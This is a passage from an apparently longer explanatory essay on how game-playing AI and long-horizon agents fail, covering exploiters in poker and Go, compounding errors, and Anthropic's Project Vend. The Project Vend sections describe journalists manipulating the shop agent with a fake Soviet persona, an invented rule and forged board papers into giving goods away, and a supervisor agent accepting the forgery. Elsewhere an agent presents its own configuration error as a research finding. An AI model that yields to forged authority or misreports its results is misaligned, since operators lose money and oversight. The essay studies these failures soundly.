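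Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, yet local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Both figures are only lower bounds, so they do not prove that Slumbot is more exploitable, but they are another reason not to treat a match result as a measure of worst-case play.

The competition programs' developers simplified the game by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes, then found a near-equilibrium for this simplified game instead of the full one. During play, each program matched the real situation to the closest simplified one. Both simplifications cause errors, and the test shows which kind of error an opponent was exploiting.

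Hyperborean 2014 lost because of how it grouped hands. The method won 4,789 units against it using only bet sizes that the program had prepared for, and did no better with the full range of 56 sizes. The program misjudged its hands in familiar betting situations, and the method exploited those mistakes.

Full Cards had the opposite weakness. It treated every hand separately but had prepared for only four options: folding, calling, betting the pot and betting everything. Local best response lost 536 units when it kept to these options, but won 2,403 with the full range of bet sizes. Even a handful of unfamiliar sizes was enough for it to win 1,849. The opponent won by steering, creating situations that the program had never prepared for.

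The failure against Full Cards also shows that an attacker's poor result is weak evidence of safety. A best response can't do worse than an equilibrium strategy, which at least breaks even, so a loss of 536 only means the method played badly. An exact best response limited to the same four options would have won 90.

DeepStack recomputes its strategy at each decision for the actual cards and bets. Local best response lost to it in every setting, including those with unusual bet sizes. DeepStack also won an average of 486 units per hand against 33 professional players over 44,852 hands, after a correction that removes much of the luck. These results are much better evidence than Full Cards could offer, but local best response plans only one action ahead, and each professional played at most 3,000 hands.

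### Learned best responses

The assumption that nobody will bet again makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with learning so the approach would work in other games. Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding a best response becomes an ordinary learning problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. Their exploiter searches ahead with a neural network that it trains by playing against the fixed opponent. In games with hidden cards, it samples what the opponent might hold, using the opponent's strategy to calculate the probabilities.

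The learned exploiter usually came close to a best response's gain where the exact figure was known. It achieved 93% of that gain against the trained Leduc player described above and 97% against a similar Liar's Dice player. Timbers and colleagues also compared it with local best response against very simple opponents in no-limit poker with four betting options.

| Opponent | Share of the possible gain: learned exploiter | Share of the possible gain: local best response |
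|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response does well against a player who always calls because its built-in assumption is correct for that player. Beating a random player takes planning over several actions, which local best response cannot do. A tester who used only one of the two methods would have underestimated how much can be won from one of these opponents by about a third.

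In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained a strong program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, and an exploiter that learned to beat it reliably. Letting the program search more made the exploit take longer to find but did not prevent it. But the exploit was narrow. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, when the program passed and lost under computer scoring. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win.

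In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of a similar program but never learned to beat the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against them by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions could still be beaten, since the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, well below full strength. KataGo's attackers avoided this problem by starting with weak versions of their target.

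The same doubt applies when an exploiter's winnings merely shrink. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that learned best responses to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, saw their winnings fall to about 0.25 units per round against later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the figure is again a lower bound, because a better exploiter might win more.

Learned exploiters also take much longer to compute than exact ones. In Leduc, an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second, while the learned version took 150 seconds, so there is little reason to use learning where an exact calculation is feasible.

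### Language models against exact equilibrium

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to language models in *GENSTRAT*. They wrote a program that generates new betting games with hidden cards, so that models can't rely on memorised solutions, and had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. *GENSTRAT* reports solutions for 27 of the games, 26 of them exact and one with a negligible error.

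Ten models played against the equilibrium strategy in the solved games. The five leading models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

Shadarevian and colleagues also scored 66,306 individual decisions from 24 of the solved games. The regret of a decision is the number of chips it loses compared with the best action, assuming both sides play the rest of the deal at equilibrium. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The leading models together had zero regret in 98% of decisions in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest, while the weakest group fell from 89% to 69%. The figures for the hardest third come from only two games, because most of the others were too large to solve.

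Errors have little chance to compound in such short games. GPT-6 Astra made fewer than three decisions per deal in the tournament, so if 0.9% of its decisions are errors, about one deal in 40 contains an error.

But a player can make a high share of zero-regret decisions and still have a large weakness. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock has zero regret on every throw by this definition, because rock does as well as any other choice against equilibrium play. Yet that player loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. The score depends on whether each action belongs in an equilibrium strategy, but not on whether the player chooses it with the right frequency.

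The researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium strategy varies its action. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. They then estimated that an opponent playing the best response to each model's pattern of answers would gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top group and 0.13 against the weakest group.

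These estimates assume that the model plays every other decision at equilibrium, so they measure how much it loses by being predictable in those particular situations, not its full exploitability. The equilibrium strategy won 0.88 chips per deal from the weakest models without trying to exploit them, nearly seven times the estimated 0.13, and a best response would win at least as much. For GPT-6 Astra, the estimate leaves out the 0.9% of decisions with some regret. An opponent might steer it towards those decisions more often than ordinary play does, and the matches against the equilibrium were too noisy to check a figure as small as 0.02.

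An opponent would also have to know how the model plays. In the tournament, each match was a single deal against an unnamed opponent, with no memory of earlier deals, so players could not learn an opponent's habits. Another of the paper's experiments suggests how much this knowledge helps. Language models wrote fixed strategies for some of the games, and other models played against those strategies. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without seeing the strategy and 1.02 when it could read the strategy, which is a perfect score within sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.71 to 1.01.

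Smaller models can be far more predictable. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games against four opponents each. They examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy varies its action with the situation. In 10 of them, the model's action never changed. This was partly because the settings made each model always give its most probable answer. Across a wider set of 46 combinations, adding a little randomness cut the number with completely constant play from 16 to 5.

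### Objections to exploitability

Exploitability can give very different players the same score. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, even though the first is the better player. In games such as chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, exploitability is therefore nearly useless for comparing programs that always make the same choice in a given position. Timbers and colleagues suggest instead measuring how hard the exploit is to learn. Tseng and colleagues later took a similar approach, measuring the computing power needed to beat Go programs.

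The measure also doesn't reflect how well a strategy does against weak opponents. An equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always chooses rock. In Leduc, the near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won from the trained player, though in Liar's Dice it won 87%.

Equilibrium-style play can lose many chips in practice, as one of the GENSTRAT games shows. The game uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times in 13, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3, which called every time, and lost six chips on each bluff. Astra ranked first overall but scored 0.95 chips per game below average in this game. GPT-5.4 always folded the queen, which an opponent could exploit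 by bluffing more often, but it did well because almost no player in the tournament bluffed.

Researchers who want a program to win more from weak players often compare its winnings with those of a best response. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this for a poker agent that learns to adapt to its opponents. The agent's advantage over a version without this ability was largest against moderately exploitable players. Against near-equilibrium players, a best response gains almost nothing, so the comparison is mostly noise.

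Exploiting an opponent usually means becoming exploitable. Always playing paper against the rock-heavy player earns 0.25 per game, but an opponent who switches to scissors would then win every game. Playing paper half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise earns 0.125 per game and limits the worst-case loss to 0.5. Low exploitability therefore matters most when somebody may be studying the player, and less when opponents are weak and unlikely to adapt.

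### A champion looks for weaknesses

Some games hide too much information for these methods. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em, so an exploiter cannot keep track of the probability of each one. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues instead gave a human expert time to look for weaknesses in their program, Ataraxos.

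The expert was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, with time to prepare between games, and knew that it would not adapt to him. The researchers paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

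If the games had been independent and the two sides equally strong, at least 15 wins in 16 decisive games would have occurred by chance about once in 3,900 series. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer could adapt as he learned, but this should have helped him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this advantage a large handicap for the program.

Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 Stratego World Championship. This suggests that it plays well against many styles, but not that it can withstand a determined opponent. The top-ranked human player had longer to look for weaknesses in the team's program for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces per side, but lost two series of 50 games against it.

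Ataraxos chooses its starting arrangement and its moves partly at random, so an opponent can't simply repeat a winning game. When the researchers reduced this randomness too quickly in training, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

The series is good evidence that an expert can't find a reliable winning method within 20 games. But Niemeijer could only play and observe, and an attacker with far greater resources might still find one. This happened in Go, where Kellin Pelrine beat programs using a method that a trained attacker with such resources had found.

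## Long tasks with no opponent

In the games so far, an opponent could exploit the system's errors or steer it towards them. A software agent that fixes a bug or merges spreadsheets usually has no opponent. If it gets nearly every step right and still fails the task, only compounding errors can explain the failure, so these tasks show how much damage compounding does by itself.

### From step accuracy to task length

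As before, a system that gets each step right with probability p completes n independent steps without a mistake with probability p^n. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives the length H at which success falls to a level s:

H = ln s / ln p.

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) for a 50% chance of success. Halving the error rate, 1 − p, therefore doubles the length H.

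Sinha and colleagues apply the formula to a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. It measures length by the time people need to do the task, not by the number of steps. By the formula, step accuracy only has to rise from 99.86% to 99.93% for the length to double from 512 steps to 1,024.

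A 50% success rate is low for most work, and requiring a higher one means tasks must be much shorter. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.999, a system has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without failure. For a 90% chance, the limit is 105 steps, and for a 99% chance it is 10.

### Step accuracy over a long run

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

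Seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this without reasoning before they answered. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If per-turn accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. Measured turn by turn, accuracy did fall as the runs went on.

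The decline could come from the growing length of the text the model reads, or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Both causes mattered. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, so scale largely solved the problem of length. But their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

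Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded success rather than likely continuations, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Deleting old turns helped considerably for a model that does not reason first. That fix suits a running total, where only the latest number matters, but many real tasks depend on much earlier steps. Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and contained errors.

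Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. In another test, the researchers gave each model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The step accuracy implied by each length can be calculated with the formula.

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
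| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

An ordinary test of single steps would hardly distinguish these three models, although GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini's.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found that agents kept repeating or building on their own mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough judgements, since it is often unclear which step of an open-ended task was wrong.

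### Forecasts for agent tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how success declines on more varied work. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in total. They classed a task as short if a person would need up to 5 minutes, medium for 5 to 30 minutes, long for 30 minutes to two hours, and very long for over two hours.

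The paper forecasts success on long tasks by treating a long task as four short ones in a row and raising each model's short-task success rate to the fourth power. It reports this forecast for Qwen3 30B, and the other forecasts in the table come from the same calculation.

| Model | Success on short tasks | Forecast for long tasks | Actual success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
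| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Average of all ten models | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. The results for Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo support this. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a forecast of 28.6%. But on long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than forecast, and GLM's shortfall is well within its margin of error.

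Averaging the models' success rates before forecasting can also make it look as if agents recover from a large share of their errors. Raising the average short-task rate of 76.3% to the fourth power gives a long-task forecast of about 34%, far below the actual 50.5%. Forecasting each model separately and then averaging gives 45.6%, because the strong models are expected to keep most of their success and pull the average up. This accounts for most of the gap and leaves about five points to explain.

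The exponent of four is also a guess. Long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones, but the time a person needs doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent will take. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The formula would match Qwen3 30B's result exactly if long tasks had 5.4 times as many steps as short ones, and Mistral Small's if they had 1.5 times as many. Average success was slightly higher on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones.

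A short-task score and a single exponent do not reliably predict success on long tasks, and the prediction can be too high or too low. The figures are not enough to tell whether errors within a run are independent. To find out, researchers would need to know which steps went wrong in each run and have results from longer versions of the same tasks rather than different tasks. The test's limits may also have affected the results, because it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same call.

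Someone choosing a model by its short-task score would have missed quite large differences on longer tasks. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost level on short tasks, but on very long ones Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%. The decline also varied widely by type of work. On a score that gives partial credit for completed subtasks, the average for programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

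### Correlated errors and recovery

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster declines to correlated errors, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But if one error is enough to ruin a task, correlation alone slows the decline. Take a task of 100 steps with an average error rate of 1% per step. With independent errors, 36.6% of runs contain no mistake. If instead half the runs are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, 56.6% of runs contain no mistake, because the same average number of errors falls in fewer runs.

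Differences between the steps of a single run have the opposite effect, making the true success rate lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a task has 195 steps, and the agent always gets 194 of them right but gets the remaining one right only 40% of the time. Its average step accuracy is 99.7%, so the formula predicts a success rate of 55%, but the true rate is 40%. Multiplying unequal probabilities always gives a smaller result than multiplying their average by itself the same number of times.

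For a given average step accuracy p, the success rate on n-step tasks is higher than p^n if some runs are easier than others, and lower if some steps are harder than others. Real tasks vary in both ways, so a close match with p^n may be a coincidence. If self-conditioning lowers accuracy during a run, a forecast based on short tasks will also be too optimistic, because short tasks contain only early steps.

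An agent's ability to repair its errors can matter more than any of this. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps is 90.5% instead of 36.6%. The arithmetic is the same for a game player whose opponent misses nine blunders in ten. A tendency to stick to mistaken ideas is harmful here because the agent will not repair their consequences. Khanal and colleagues may be right about correlation in this sense, but success rates alone cannot confirm it.

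Khanal and colleagues' data on when runs fail suggest that many decisive errors come early. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. GLM failed about a third of its very long tasks, so these early endings would make up roughly three quarters of its failures there. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%, or about half of its failures on very long tasks. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign of correlated errors, but it may just mean that long tasks are harder to start. Either way, small errors accumulating over hundreds of steps would not produce this pattern, because they would spread the failures over the whole run.

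Khanal and colleagues also try to detect when an agent loses its way, which they call a meltdown. They flag a run when the last five tool calls are unusually varied. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of very long tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these two had the highest partial-credit scores on such tasks. The researchers suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that the measure flags ordinary work. With five calls, exceeding the threshold of 1.711 bits of entropy requires at least four different tools, which a capable agent often has reason to use. An agent stuck on a single tool would have an entropy of zero and never be flagged.

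The researchers tried to help agents keep track of long tasks by giving them a notepad whose contents reappeared on every turn, but none of the ten models did better on long and very long tasks. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score dropped by 0.14, perhaps because keeping notes used up steps and context.

### The hard step that voting cannot repair

If an agent's own history misleads it, an obvious remedy is to hide that history. Meyerson and colleagues did this in their million-move Towers of Hanoi run, where they gave each model call only the current position and chose each move by vote. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on a second puzzle and found where it fails.

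In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces have to swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 143 for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out.

The two puzzles produced different patterns of error. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move in versions with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few of them once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at n = 15.

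Voting works very well when errors are spread evenly across steps, but it fails when they are concentrated on a step that the model usually gets wrong. In the 195-step task with an average accuracy of 99.7%, waiting until one answer is three votes ahead removes practically all evenly spread errors. But if the errors all fall on one step that the model gets right 40% of the time, and there is only one wrong alternative, the same vote picks the right answer just 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers that to under 2%.

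In the experiments, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% at n = 11, but at n = 12 the rate with voting was only 16%. Each call received only the current position, so later steps could not reveal or undo a wrong move.

Pushkin and Abbé restored some context to make recovery possible. Their method, also called LEAD, first collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they differ, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the method takes a vote on the move in question. Looking ahead can reveal that a bad move leads to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13.

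LEAD would still miss a step that the model always gets wrong in the same way, since all the answers would agree and the method would never look ahead. A second model might catch the error, because the hard steps mostly differed between models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models but did not test this.

These results also qualify the evidence on self-conditioning. GPT-5.2 was much more reliable over the eight moves when it got the first one right, so a correct history can help a model, just as a faulty one can hurt it. Hiding the history protects against accumulated mistakes but also removes this benefit. The models in these experiments all reason before they answer, which seemed to cure self-conditioning, but they still found some steps hard.

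A hard step in a long task resembles a trap position that an adversary tries to reach in a game, but no adversary has to steer the model there because the prescribed solution always includes that step.

### Epoch AI's test of real work

Real work rarely has a single right move at each step. Epoch AI therefore tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% on a task would mean Epoch could hand that task over to the model.

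In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the first round gave 11 tasks to six models. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Hong repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index.

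The average share of requirements met is similar to a per-step score, while the outcome is whether Epoch would accept the work. Even modest compounding would create a large gap between the two. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model with an 82% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would do so about 1% of the time.

The requirements are probably not independent or equally hard, though. Hong and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect success on the easier ones. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement, and they were better at proposing promising research directions than at turning them into workable experiments. The failures seem to come more from a few hard steps than from small errors spread evenly through the work. If so, repeated attempts might not help much.

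An early mistake can go uncorrected throughout a long task. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake was easy to fix, but the agent would first have had to recognise it. Hong's November results suggest that this difficulty is general, since the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

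The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks remain in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can already do makes this result more likely. The finding is still good evidence that a model can score 65% or even 82% with work that an employer would send back.

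### Nobody was looking for the errors

None of these researchers chose tasks to make a particular agent fail. Sinha and colleagues drew their words at random, Khanal and colleagues gave every model the same 396 tasks, and Epoch used work that it needed done anyway.

On long and very long tasks together, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 44.6% of the time, but its success rate was 68.2% in web research and only 12.1% in programming. An adversary who knew this and could choose the task would choose programming, where the agent fails nearly nine times in ten. An adversary might also exploit self-conditioning by planting mistakes in the text that an agent reads. The experiments with altered histories do not show how well this would work, since they changed the model's own answers rather than text from somebody else.

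Errors would also be harder to repair if the agent were dealing with hostile people. A bug stays in place until the agent finds it, and a failing test keeps failing in the same way. But a customer who receives a refund by mistake may take the money and leave before the agent can correct the error.

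## An AI shopkeeper among customers who wanted free goods

In 2025, Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. The agent had a long task and faced adversaries, because many customers enjoyed trying to trick it.

### The first phase

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Its agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products. It started with some money and was told it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published contains no warning about dishonest customers.

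Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius did much of the routine work adequately. It found suppliers for unusual products, reordered goods when they ran low, and refused requests for sensitive items. But over about a month it lost money, and the steepest drop came from buying metal cubes. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, then bought a lot of cubes that it had priced below cost.

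Staff also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius then announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Claudius made some of its mistakes without any adversary. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The first phase therefore mixed poor shopkeeping with exploitation, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. But in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the biggest reason Claudius did worse than agents in a simulated shop was that people could interact with it.

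By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that handled small tasks well but never made a meaningful profit, even with regular help. On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool the agent.

One deal in the report shows how much a single decision can cost. During a "happy hour", an agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 bill out of the new credit. This left the customer with $49,000 of free credit, when all of Andon Labs' machines together had made just over $14,000 in sales. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders, so the deal seems to have caused no actual loss.

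If the average sale was $10, sales of $14,000 would mean about 1,400 transactions. If all of them except this deal were sound, 99.9% would count as good, even though the deal would have cost an average of $35 per transaction. An average in dollars would have revealed the problem, but only after the deal had gone through.

### The second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists new tools, including a customer database, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. New prompts made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation.

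Ordinary trading improved a great deal. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and it credits much of this to the new procedures. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the supervisor shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same underlying model.

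The profits are weak evidence that Claudius had become harder to exploit. Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and product range over the same months, and its staff had begun to tire of pushing for deals. Fewer attempts would have raised profits even if each attempt was as likely to succeed as before.

New tactics could still work on the agents. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the new CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in. Both agents were also ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic concluded that Claudius had become much better at honest business but was still an easy target for adversarial testers.

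### Three weeks in a newsroom

As Anthropic's staff lost interest in testing Claudius, the company invited *The Wall Street Journal* to try both versions. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial that began in mid-November. Claudius started with $1,000, and nearly 70 journalists could message it. The shop had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it and recorded what was inside.

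| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Purchases | A person had to approve each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| Supervising agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| What brought prices to zero | A false compliance claim | Forged board papers |

While only a handful of colleagues were in the chat, the first version of Claudius followed its rules and refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Its resistance weakened after the other journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free.

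Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, prolonged the giveaway by telling Claudius that charging for goods broke a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He had invented the rule. Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

The second version arrived after a week, and for a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a document that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the staff. She also forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the notes looked fabricated, and Seymour replied that Long must get a board member to confirm them. After the two agents discussed it further,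 Seymour accepted the supposed board decision, and everything was free again.

The $80 limit would have stopped the PlayStation order, but it applied only to purchases. Claudius gave away goods the shop already owned by setting their prices to zero, which required no purchase. In the first version, Stern had to approve purchases, so the PlayStation presumably got past a human check as well.

The final loss is unclear. Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red at the end of the first version, before the newspaper returned the PlayStation. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, but the newspaper published no final accounts.

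### What an average would have shown

Neither Anthropic nor the *Journal* published a score for Claudius's individual decisions, but Long's first conversation allows a rough estimate. If Claudius wrote half of the 140 messages and only the announcement of free goods did damage, about 69 of its 70 replies (98.6%) were harmless. This estimate is generous, because some earlier replies must have accepted parts of the false story.

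An average over sales would look very different from an average over decisions, because Claudius made only one bad decision about prices but every sale after they dropped to zero lost money. In chess, by contrast, the moves after a losing blunder raise the average.

Steering explains most of the gap between Claudius's routine work and the result. Claudius had handled ordinary requests, so the journalists created situations in which giving goods away seemed like the right decision, and they took the goods each time it made a mistake. Compounding might also have contributed, if the long history of conversations made later mistakes more likely.

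### Stress test or gullible agent

Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius's performance might have deteriorated because its context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and limits. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, considered the trial a successful stress test. He told Stern that everything that broke was something to fix, and that earlier models would have done far worse. He also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude that customers use.

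The context explanation fits the timing, since both versions of Claudius resisted at first and gave in later. But a longer history also contains more attempts at persuasion, so the trial can't separate the two effects. Anthropic could test this by giving the same forged papers to a copy of Claudius with an empty history.

Critics saw gullibility as a more basic weakness. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Project Vend*, his comment on the first phase, that it was his first thought when he read about the set-up. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that language models in general are far more gullible than people. They blame training that aims to please users and concentrates on average cases, while security depends on extreme ones. Anthropic partly agrees and suspects that many of Claudius's problems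 came from its training to be helpful.

Schneier and Raghavan also say that a worker at a drive-through restaurant might ask the boss about a strange demand, whereas a language model just decides. Claudius did ask its boss about the board papers, but this failed because the boss was another AI agent and the same documents could persuade it too.

The two sides disagree mainly about how hard the problem is to fix. Graham expects a model like Claudius to make a lot of money one day, while Schneier and Raghavan, in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), say that resisting such attacks will require fundamental advances in AI science. Both could be right if developers rely on checks outside the model. At one of Andon Labs' other sites, people copied an employee's Slack profile and convinced the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent's decision was as bad as any in the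 newsroom, but no order went out because a person still had to complete every purchase.

### No control group and no count of attempts

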